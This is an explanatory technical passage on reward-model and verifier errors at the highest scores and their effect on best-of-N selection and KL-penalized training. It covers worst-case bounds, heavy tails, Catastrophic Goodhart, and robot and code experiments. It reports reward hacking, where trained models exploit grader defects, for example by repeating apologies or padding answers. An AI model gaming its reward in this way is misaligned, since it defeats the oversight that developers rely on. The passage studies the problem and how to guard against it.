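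The average size of a grader's errors is therefore not enough to predict the effect of selecting the top-scored output. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, a study of robot planning, Bakshi and Bose (2026) calculate the worst case when only the spread of the errors is known. If the errors across N candidates have standard deviation σ, the top-scored candidate's advantage over the average candidate can be overstated by as much as σ√(N−1), or about 16σ for N = 256. By comparison, the highest of 256 Gaussian scores lies only about three standard deviations above the average. The worst case requires almost all of the error to be in the top-scored candidate's score. Independent Gaussian errors would practically never be distributed this way, but errors from a defect that selection exploits might be.

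When scores have a fixed maximum, as on a scale from 1 to 10, the judge's errors are limited in size, and with enough candidates several will usually score 10. If the system picks among those at random, V(N) settles at the average quality of all outputs that score 10.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that a system should pick the top-scored output when scores have light tails and select more cautiously when they have heavy ones. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers a broad class of score distributions, including some with moderately heavy tails. It shows that the winning score among N outputs grows no faster than a power of log N, and concludes that best-of-N selection avoids the severe collapse possible in training. But this bound on the score does not guarantee quality. Some distributions in that class have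 tails heavier than Laplace, and for those Gui and colleagues prove that quality still returns to the average.

### Larger errors on bad outputs

In the model so far, the grader's scores are equally erratic on good and bad work. A real grader may score correct answers consistently but give incorrect ones scores from very low to very high, depending on how convincing they look. This difference in spread changes the result even when all the errors are Gaussian.

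Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect answers. If both kinds are equally common, an answer is 3.3 times as likely to be correct as incorrect at a score of 2, and twice as likely at a score of 4. But it is 17 times as likely to be incorrect as correct at a score of 6, and about 11,000 times as likely at a score of 8. Correct answers score higher on average, but incorrect answers get almost all of the highest scores because their scores vary more.

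Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the errors are Gaussian and their spread depends on quality, then as scores rise, outputs come increasingly from the quality level with the widest spread of errors. When that is the worst level, selection with a large N chooses the worst outputs. This is worse than the effect of heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality, which only bring the result back to the average.

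*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains that selection succeeds when the highest-scored correct answer outscores the highest-scored incorrect one. When N, the number of sampled answers, is small, this depends on whether a random correct answer usually outscores a random incorrect one, but when N is large, it depends on which group's scores have the heavier upper tail. As N grows, accuracy can therefore rise or fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

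For Gaussian scores, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher average (μ_c > μ_w) and incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). The typical highest score in each group is roughly its average plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Setting the two equal gives the N at which the incorrect answers catch up:

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

In the example above, N* is e², or about 7. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers were 1.5 instead of 2, N* would be e⁸, or about 3,000. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore change N* by a factor of hundreds. N* is also only an approximate crossing point, not the N with the highest accuracy.

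This account agrees with the one based on calibration curves. When answers are either right or wrong, the odds that an answer with a given score is correct equal the overall odds of a correct answer multiplied by the ratio of the score density for correct answers to that for incorrect answers at that score. If incorrect answers dominate the upper tail, Q falls there. Looking at correct and incorrect answers separately also shows why the overall shape of the scores is a poor guide, because a heavy upper tail is harmless, and even useful, if correct answers produce it. This limits any rule based on scores alone, such as the rule in *Best-of-Tails*, and helps explain why the spread of the top scores predicted so little in Gui and colleagues' data.

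Yano and colleagues examined 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, using six reward models. On three sets of answers to mathematics problems, correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 combinations of reward model and answer set, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16 of them. On individual problems, both of these conditions for an eventual decline held in 71% of cases.

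Even so, overall accuracy kept rising. With one reward model it rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192, and three others for which the paper gives figures also improved over that range. Accuracy did fall sharply on the problems that Yano and colleagues identified as cases of reward hacking, from 15.8% to 3.7% with the smallest reward model. But they chose those problems because selection failed on them, so the drop is little evidence of how common the failure is.

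At least two things could explain why the Gaussian condition predicts more decline than occurred. First, the crossing point may lie beyond 8,192 answers for many problems. Second, variance measures spread in both directions, while selection depends only on the highest scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer tail towards low values for all six reward models. Much of their extra variance therefore came from very low-scoring answers, which are never selected.

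### When a defect becomes visible

A defect in the top share d of scores can affect the result only if at least one of the N outputs falls in that share. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − d)^N, which is close to Nd when N is much smaller than 1/d. Two graders that differ only in the top share d can therefore differ in the expected result, V(N), by at most Nd times the full range of quality. If the defect affects one output in 10,000, it changes the expected result of choosing among 64 outputs by less than 0.7% of that range. The defect has its full effect only when N is well above 1/d.

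The decline can begin earlier than that, because the gains from selection shrink as N grows. In the worked example, V(N) peaks near 1/√d, which is 10 for a defect in the top 1% and about 32 for a defect in the top 0.1%. By N = 1/d, the defect has removed well over half the value.

No experiment with at most K outputs per prompt can show that selection remains safe beyond K. Gui and colleagues prove that for any rising curve there is another that is almost identical up to K but later returns to the average. Rare, very large errors are enough to cause this. A grader whose errors are Gaussian on all but one output in a million might still fail once the number of outputs is large enough for the rare errors to decide which one is selected.

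To look for such defects directly, Gui and colleagues measure tail excess, the average true quality among the top-scored outputs minus the average true quality overall:

T = (1/(1 − τ)) ∫_τ^1 (Q(u) − μ) du,

where μ is the overall average and τ is the rank at which the top group begins. A positive value means that the top-scored outputs are better than random ones, and a negative value means that they are worse.

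The tail excess depends on the width of the top group. In the worked example, the tail excess of the top 1% is −0.49, because those outputs are worthless and the average is 0.49. The tail excess of the top eighth is +0.37, because the good outputs between the 87.5th and 99th percentiles outweigh the bad ones above them. Measuring only the top eighth would therefore miss the problem. The group should be about as narrow as the top 1/N for the N in use, which requires enough reference data in that range.

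### Simulated graders

In October 2026, Gui and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated scores. They combined nine kinds of error, six levels of correlation between score and quality, and three distributions of quality. This gave 162 combinations, each with 20,000 sets of up to 512 outputs.

A third of the combinations used quality spread evenly between two limits, as the theory assumes. With Gaussian errors, the chosen output's quality improved steadily up to N = 512, and with Laplace errors it never clearly declined. It rose and then fell in all 24 combinations with the heaviest-tailed errors (Student's t with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom). Student's t errors with 30 degrees of freedom also have heavy tails in theory, but the decline is too slow to appear by N = 512.

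A higher overall correlation between score and quality delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best number of candidates, N, from 12 to 32. At N = 512, the loss in quality fell from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

Twelve further simulations used Gaussian errors whose size depended on quality. When the errors were largest on good outputs, the selected output's quality was still highest at N = 512 in all six cases. When they were largest on bad outputs, it peaked at an N between 4 and 32 and then declined in four of six cases. In the worst of these, quality fell by 1.94 standard deviations from its peak and ended below that of random selection. In another, the grader still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

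These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they cannot show which kinds of error real graders make.

### Mathematics answers with and without the question

In a test with real reward models, Gui and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition-style mathematics problems in MATH-500. Four reward models then scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The answers were the same both times, so any change in the result had to come from the scores.

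One of the four, Tulu-3 8B, clearly failed without the question. With the question, its accuracy peaked at N = 64 and then stayed nearly flat. Without it, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell 6 percentage points by N = 256 (95% interval 3 to 9 points). Removing the question also changed the tail excess of its top 1% from +0.054 to −0.031, which means its highest-scored answers were correct less often than average.

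The missing question alone does not explain why the grader failed at the highest scores. Removing the question also changed the input format, making the answer appear as if the user had written it, and this unfamiliar format may have been an important cause. When Gui and colleagues kept the normal format and replaced the question with a placeholder, the best N was 96 and the later decline was too small to distinguish from noise. Pairing answers with the wrong questions lowered the best N to 16, again without a clear decline afterward.

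The other reward models showed no clear decline in either format, and none of the four showed one on GSM8K. One of them, Skywork Qwen3-4B, kept improving up to N = 256 on MATH-500 even without the question.

The top-scored answers in the failing condition were shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer. The automatic checker needed a marked answer to compare with the solution, so it may have counted some correct answers as wrong because it couldn't find one. The reward model wasn't simply favoring long answers, a common explanation for this kind of failure.

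### Sixty-five pairs of task and reward model

The broadest evidence covers 65 pairs of task and reward model. Only six pairs, all in code generation, had negative tail excess in the top eighth of scores. Four language models generated the answers, with 32 answers per prompt. The code problems were short Python exercises from the MBPP+ set, and the other tasks covered mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and instruction-following.

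In three of the six, accuracy was highest at N = 1, before any selection. Choosing the top-scored of 32 programs lowered it by 17 percentage points with both InternLM2-7B and Starling-7B, and by 8 with Nemotron-340B. Nemotron was by far the largest of the 13 reward models, so size did not prevent the harm. The pair with a fourth reward model, Eurus-7B, was the only one of the 65 in which accuracy clearly rose and then clearly fell. Accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 6 points lower by N = 32. The evidence of harm was weaker in the other two.

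The high-scoring incorrect programs were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to describe it in a comment string. They were less likely to include examples or tests. These associations don't establish what the reward models were responding to.

The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, and the sign also varied by language model for the other five reward models. An N that is safe for one language model's programs may therefore be unsafe for another's, even with the same grader and task.

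The reward models in these six cases ranked poorly overall, unlike the grader in the worked example, which ranks well overall and fails only at the top. They ordered between 39% and 54% of pairs of outputs correctly, at best slightly better than guessing, so an ordinary check of ranking accuracy would have revealed the problem. Across the 65 pairs, low ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on N would help almost as well as tail excess did (0.972 against 0.983, where 0.5 is chance).

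This is good evidence that graders don't always fail on the highest-scored answers, at least when choosing among up to 32. It is much weaker evidence about choosing among more, because the top eighth of 32 answers is only four, and a defect confined to the top 1% would have had little effect on their average. The language models that wrote the answers also date from 2024, and newer ones may make more convincing mistakes.

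### Selecting robot actions

Two studies from November 2026 found similar effects in robots, where a wrong choice can cause physical harm. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. The model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A verifier, acting as the grader, simulated each sequence and scored its safety and progress on the task.

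Khattar and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. One version got object positions wrong by about 10 centimetres, and two others simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly. The robot always acted in the accurate simulation, so they could compare each selected action's score with its real effect.

Across all 60 tasks, selection with the faulty verifiers still helped a little on average, though their errors removed much of the benefit. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% of runs, compared with 4.5% for the perfect verifier.

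Results did get worse in some groups of tasks. In difficult tasks near a simulated person, with the verifier that exaggerated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose their examples after seeing the results, so these examples show that a reversal can happen but not how often it does. When they ran more repetitions, the pattern in this group remained, but a similar pattern in another group weakened. The predicted scores also fell between N = 30 and N = 75 in both groups, so neither is a clear case of quality falling while the score rises.

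The study's most useful result for safety is that, as N increased, more of the selected actions were ones the verifier wrongly predicted to be safe. Their number rose from 17 to 50 under one error in the arm's response and from 16 to 42 under the other, over nearly the same number of decisions. A rule that rejects every action predicted to be unsafe would not have removed any of them.

Khattar and colleagues tested such a rule with the position errors and found 95 unsafe selections at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75. With five candidates, the rule selected nothing at 268 decisions because no action looked safe, while with 75 it always found one that did. Part of the increase may instead have come from selections in those difficult situations.

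Bakshi and Bose found a clearer reversal with verifiers that learned from preference data. Their candidates were slightly altered copies of one good action, and they measured performance by the total reward the robot earned on two tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate. With a verifier trained on 500 comparisons, choosing the highest-scored of 16 candidates earned less than using a single altered action. The reward fell from 755 to 530 on the drawer task and from 878 to 375 on the plate task. When the verifier was trained on 2,000 comparisons instead, selection beat a single altered action at every number of candidates they tested.

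They also examined a planner that weights 256 possible plans by their scores and, at its most aggressive setting, nearly always follows the top-scored one. One of its graders was trained on 300 comparisons made by a person and matched 97% of the comparisons set aside for testing. With that grader, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

Of the 300 comparisons, 55 had been too close for the person to decide. When Bakshi and Bose used the correct order for all 300 pairs, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs, but when they left out those 55 pairs, it never opened. The planner's candidates were all variations on the same plan, so the planner needed a grader that could separate candidates of nearly equal quality. Agreement on easy comparisons did not measure that ability.

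Another drawer grader, trained on 500 comparisons, had a test accuracy of 88%, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true performance among the plans it had to choose from. On a hopping-robot task, by contrast, a grader with a correlation of only 0.08 on its original data reached 0.66 on the planner's own candidates. Bakshi and Bose conclude that a grader has to be checked on the outputs it will choose from.

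## How do errors among top scores affect a model trained on them?

Unlike best-of-N selection, training changes the model that writes the outputs. The grader then scores the changed model's outputs, and the next update builds on the same grading errors, so an error that would have spoiled one selected answer can become a recurring pattern in the model's outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Because apologies earned high scores, the model being trained kept producing them until the training run collapsed.

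### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

To limit such exploitation, developers usually penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. The reward model learned from outputs like those of the starting model, so its scores should be most reliable for similar outputs. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training looks for the model π that maximizes

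average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

summed over all possible outputs y. For each output, the logarithm measures how much more likely training has made it, and the sum averages this over the trained model's outputs. The KL divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. If training eliminates half of the starting model's outputs, counted by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, it is log 2, or 0.69. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.

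This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the score and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model thus multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. The reason is that, at the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't bring any gain. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every output, and solving for π(y) gives the formula. With β = 0.2, an output that scores 0.2 higher than another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it, and one that scores a full point higher becomes 148 times as likely.

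Unlike best-of-N selection, training with this penalty uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Adding a constant to every score still changes nothing, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Scale compression therefore weakens the push towards the best outputs, and a single greatly overrated output can outweigh many good ones.

### The 2022 experiments with a gold grader

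The best-known measurements of how training goes wrong come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true quality throughout training would have required a very large number of human ratings, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and measured the result with the gold model.

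The score from the small reward model kept rising as optimization continued. The gold score rose with it at first, then peaked and fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. Simple curves fitted the gold score well when they plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N selection, which also has a KL divergence from the starting model, the curve was

R(d) = d (a − b d),

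and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d (a − b log d).

Here R is the gain in gold score, a reflects the early benefit of optimization, and b reflects how strongly the reward model's errors erode it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to N = 60,000.

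Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the size of the trained language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one did not measurably improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the model stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would have. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it fits the formula above, in which the penalty limits how far the model moves and the grader's scores determine the direction.

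Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because training produces outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of its training data but stops being true when answers become very long. As in best-of-N selection, Gaussian errors independent of quality would not cause a decline.

The gold grader was itself a reward model, so these experiments could not detect errors it shared with the smaller reward models, or cases where it disagreed with people. The same pattern also appears in some newer methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the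 gold score.

More preference data raises the highest achievable gold score only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold grader with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that range. Their theory, which assumes that quality follows a bell curve, limits the gain to a multiple of the square root of either log M or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Under this limit, going past a KL divergence of around log M adds risk without adding achievable gain, so a developer with limited data has reason to stop there. Aouad and colleagues tested this by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, not by training a model. In some of their tests, a curve in log M fitted almost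 as well as one in √(log M).

### Which scores carry the weight

*Chasing the Tail*, from September 2025, connects overoptimization to errors at particular scores. Its main theorem measures each output's true quality by its rank among the starting model's outputs, so quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the grader's scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1 and depend only on true quality, so the grader can make mistakes only by putting outputs in the wrong order. It also assumes that training reaches the exact solution above.

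Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends on β but not on the grader's mistakes. A good grader and a bad one move the model equally far, and only the quality of the result differs. With Q(u) again standing for the average true quality at score rank u, that quality is

V(β) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) w(u) du, where w(u) = e^(u/β) / (β (e^(1/β) − 1)).

This has the same form as the best-of-N formula, with an exponential weight in place of N u^(N−1). The two weights are similar near the top when N is about 1/β. The calculation also works if outputs of equal quality get different scores, so the score need not depend only on quality.

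The share of the weight that falls between ranks p and q is (e^(q/β) − e^(p/β)) / (e^(1/β) − 1). At β = 0.2, the top half of scores gets 92% of the weight. The top tenth gets (148.4 − 90.0)/147.4, or about 40%, and the bottom tenth gets (1.65 − 1)/147.4, or about 0.4%. A mistake in the top tenth therefore counts 90 times as much as the same mistake in the bottom tenth.

*Chasing the Tail* uses the theorem to compare a grader that reverses the order of only the best outputs with one that reverses only the worst. Both rank the remaining outputs correctly. Reversing the best outputs looks harmless while the KL divergence from the starting model is small, but quality collapses as it grows. The table applies the formula to graders that reverse the order within either the best or the worst half of outputs, and to the previous section's grader, which gives its top 1% of scores to worthless outputs.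 The starting model's outputs have an average quality of 0.50, or 0.49 in the last column.

| β | KL divergence | Correct ranking | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed | Top 1% worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Reversing the scores in the worst half has almost no effect on the gain at any β, but reversing those in the best half removes most of it, and quality peaks near β = 0.2 before falling back towards its starting level as the penalty weakens. The small defect in the last column hardly matters when the penalty is strong but does the most damage when it is weak, because weak penalties concentrate the weight on the top 1%.

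The size of the loss also depends on which outputs get the top scores. If a grader reverses the order of only the best tenth of outputs, its top-scored outputs are still better than 90% of all outputs, so quality never falls below 0.90, however weak the penalty becomes. Quality collapses only if bad outputs get the top scores.

The paper concludes that ranking the best outputs correctly is enough for effective training. Its calculations show nearly optimal results once the top 40% are in the right order, and at moderate KL divergence the top 10% can be enough. The range of scores that determines the outcome narrows as training goes further, so the top 10% is not enough under a strong penalty. A grader that ranks the top 10% correctly and reverses the order of everything else gives a quality of 0.49 at a penalty of β = 0.2, slightly worse than no training, but 0.84 at β = 0.05 and 0.99 at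 β = 0.01.

The theorem's figures are illustrative because they assume evenly spread scores, which real reward models don't produce. If a few scores lie far above the rest, exp(score/β) gives them much more weight than the top scores get under an even spread.

### Training with rubrics refined on strong answers

The same paper tested whether training with a grader that better distinguishes between strong answers produces a better model. Each prompt had its own rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and an answer's score was the weighted share of the criteria it met. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone, then compared two answers and revised the rubric to distinguish between them.

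One prompt asked for the diagnosis of a girl with fever and double vision. Two strong answers each scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. The revised rubric included a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met, and the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

The rubric versions differed in the answers used to revise them. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and "great" ones from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some rubrics went through several rounds of revision, each comparing the two answers that currently scored highest. The most diverse version drew on answers from 16 leading models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, with each version. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model of the same size. The table gives the percentage of comparisons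 that the trained model won.

| Training method | General prompts (selected) | General prompts (LMArena) | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating great answers, no rubric | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| First rubric only | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Revised on one good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| Revised on one great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Revised on four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
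| Revised on four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the most informative because both rubrics were revised once. *Chasing the Tail* also measured how often each kind of rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. Ties counted as disagreements, so agreement could fall below 50%. Rubrics revised on a great pair agreed more often on pairs of strong answers (45.8% against 42.2%) and slightly less often on pairs of weaker answers (66.7% against 67.9%). The rubrics revised on a great pair still produced the better model in every column, as the theorem predicts if accuracy on strong answers matters most.

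The later rows support the theorem less directly. Four great pairs improved agreement on both strong and weak answers, so the gain can't be attributed to strong answers alone. Adding diversity raised the win rates further even though agreement on strong answers fell from 49.2% to 47.9%.

In longer training runs on health and finance, models trained with the first rubric, or with one revised on a single pair, reached their best results early and then declined quickly. Models trained with rubrics revised repeatedly on diverse great answers also declined, but much later.

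GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers. The researchers used one model for both so that disagreement between a rubric writer and a separate judge would not affect the comparison. The win rates therefore reflect GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from those of people or experts. The choice of measure made a difference when the researchers trained ordinary reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences. Adding pairs of great answers to the training data raised the health win rate from 26.8% to 30.7% but left the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark based on experts' rubrics, at 0.30.

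The rubric results are more convincing because they also appeared on benchmarks of this kind. The HealthBench score rose from 0.30 with the first rubrics to 0.35 with the most diverse ones, and the score on a finance benchmark rose from 0.27 to 0.30.

### When extreme scores cost almost nothing

When scores run from 0 to 1, a grader can't overrate an output by more than 1. Many reward models have no such limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely without one. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

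A grader's score can be treated as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. If the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, another model can reach the target while its KL divergence from the starting model stays within the limit. This model behaves like the starting model almost all the time and very rarely produces an output with an enormous score.

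Suppose the starting model's chance of producing a score above t is 1/t³, so its chance of exceeding 10,000 is one in a trillion. If training raises that chance to one in a thousand, the average score rises by at least 10. The KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.001 × log(10⁹), or 0.02, because the change affects so few outputs. If training instead gives scores above a million a chance of one in 100,000, the average again rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003.

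This doesn't work with lighter tails. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), the same gain of 10 would take about 10 nats whatever the threshold. A score of 10,000 would be so improbable that making it even slightly likely would take a very large change.

The formula with exp(score/β) fails for the same reason. When scores have a heavy upper tail, the sum Z is infinite, so there is no best model, since another model always has a higher average score.

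If true quality has light tails, a model with a tiny KL divergence must have nearly the same average quality as the starting model. "Catastrophic" here means that training fails to improve the outputs, not that it makes them worse. The failure would also be hard to notice. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a less technical account of the result, points out that someone who reads a sample of the outputs may see only normal behavior.

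The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case quality might improve too. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to keep the KL divergence near a target. This limits how much the model can change, and once extreme scores are within reach, training may raise the average score more by making those scores more frequent than by improving ordinary answers.

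They also proved that average quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is essential because, as in best-of-N selection, even Gaussian errors can give the highest scores to mediocre outputs if those outputs have the widest spread of errors.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

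Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. The second model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, gave similar results on random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random strings had a heavy tail, but a chat model would rarely write such strings.

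Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the paper also used an automated search to find text that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring text it found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A model trained on Starling's scores would therefore gain little from producing rare text with extreme scores.

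This evidence has clear limits. The researchers sampled 16,000 texts, which is too few to learn much about events rarer than one in 16,000. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both reward models are now old. They also observed total scores, not errors, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. They expect heavy tails to be more common where the reward comes from the outside world, such as from financial returns.

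If these reward models are typical, heavy tails can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on quality, so that the outputs a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* likewise notes that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavy tails, the paper created them by raising the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserved the order of the scores but changed the outcome of training with a KL penalty. The training score generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model that was not used in training rose and then collapsed.

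Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty, which penalizes large increases in any single output's probability much more heavily, largely prevented the collapse. In one version, an output's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of exponentially with the score, so one extremely high score has much less influence.

Heavy tails can also develop during training. In another experiment in the same study, a language model learned to produce text that exploits a reward model's weaknesses, and under a KL penalty the upper tail of its scores became heavier than a normal distribution's. Reward scores that look light-tailed on the starting model's outputs may therefore become heavy-tailed as a model trains on them.

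A bounded score with a KL penalty can fail too. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions with a score that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. They limited each feature to three standard deviations from its usual value, which ruled out heavy tails, and used a KL penalty with β = 0.02. The score rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%.

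Most of the fall came from missing answers. The score rewarded longer responses than the 256-token limit allowed, so the model usually hit the limit before reaching the line where it was supposed to answer yes or no. The share of responses with a usable answer dropped from 90% to 11%. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but the 66% is based on only about 35 questions.

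## How is a trusted range set from reference data?

To set a trusted range, an evaluator collects outputs and obtains trusted ratings for a selected subset. The evaluator then estimates the calibration curve, applies a tolerance fixed in advance to find the range's limits, and tests those limits on new data. The ends of the scale need the most care because outputs are scarce there and selection and training depend most on extreme scores.

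### From reference outputs to limits

The reference outputs should come from the same model, prompts and settings as the outputs the grader will score. Gui and colleagues found that the programs some reward models scored highest were better than average when one language model wrote them, but worse than average when another did. Reference data from a different source can therefore lead to the wrong limits. Training also changes a model's outputs, so a range based on the starting model needs rechecking as training continues.

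Expert rating costs more than automated grading, so the evaluator can grade many outputs, sort them into bands by score, and send some from each band to the raters, with extra from the highest and lowest bands. Choosing outputs by the grader's score biases a plain average over all the rated outputs, but not the average quality within a narrow band. Suppose raters judge 300 outputs from the top 1% of scores, of which 60% are correct, and 700 from the rest, of which 50% are correct. The plain average is 53%, but weighting each group by its real share of outputs gives 50.1%.

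Raters should not see the grader's scores, because the scores might influence them. Random errors in their ratings do little harm. The bands depend on the grader's scores rather than the raters', so generous and harsh ratings tend to cancel out within a band. Setting the bands this way also avoids the regression to the mean that complicated Sunkavalli's comparison, which grouped essays by human score. Biases that raters share with the grader, such as a preference for long answers, do not cancel out.

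The average error in each score band needs a confidence interval. Suppose a grader and a panel of teachers both mark the hypothetical essays from 0 to 100, and the evaluator accepts an average error of up to 5 points. In the band from 60 to 70, the grader's scores average 2 points above the teachers' marks, and the differences have a standard deviation of 12. With 40 essays, the 95% interval for the average error is 2 ± 1.96 × 12/√40, or −1.7 to 5.7 points. The error could exceed 5, so the band does not yet qualify. With 100 essays, the interval narrows to −0.4 to 4.4, and the band qualifies. If the evaluator required only the estimate to be below 5, bands with few essays would often qualify by luck.

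Outputs for the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so the usual formula gives an interval that is too narrow. Gui and colleagues therefore resample whole prompts, each with all its outputs. They also show how much the smoothing of a curve can matter. For one reward model on mathematics problems, they estimated the best N for best-of-N selection using eight levels of smoothing. The estimates ranged from 6 to 45, while an exact calculation without smoothing gave 68. When they removed the questions, quality fell clearly at high scores, and all eight estimates were 3 or 4. A limit is hard to locate when the curve is nearly flat around it.

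The tolerance depends on how the scores will be used. Measurement requires G(s) to stay close to s, while selection only requires quality to keep rising with the score. The evaluator should set the tolerance before seeing the curve, to avoid the temptation to choose one that gives a convenient range.

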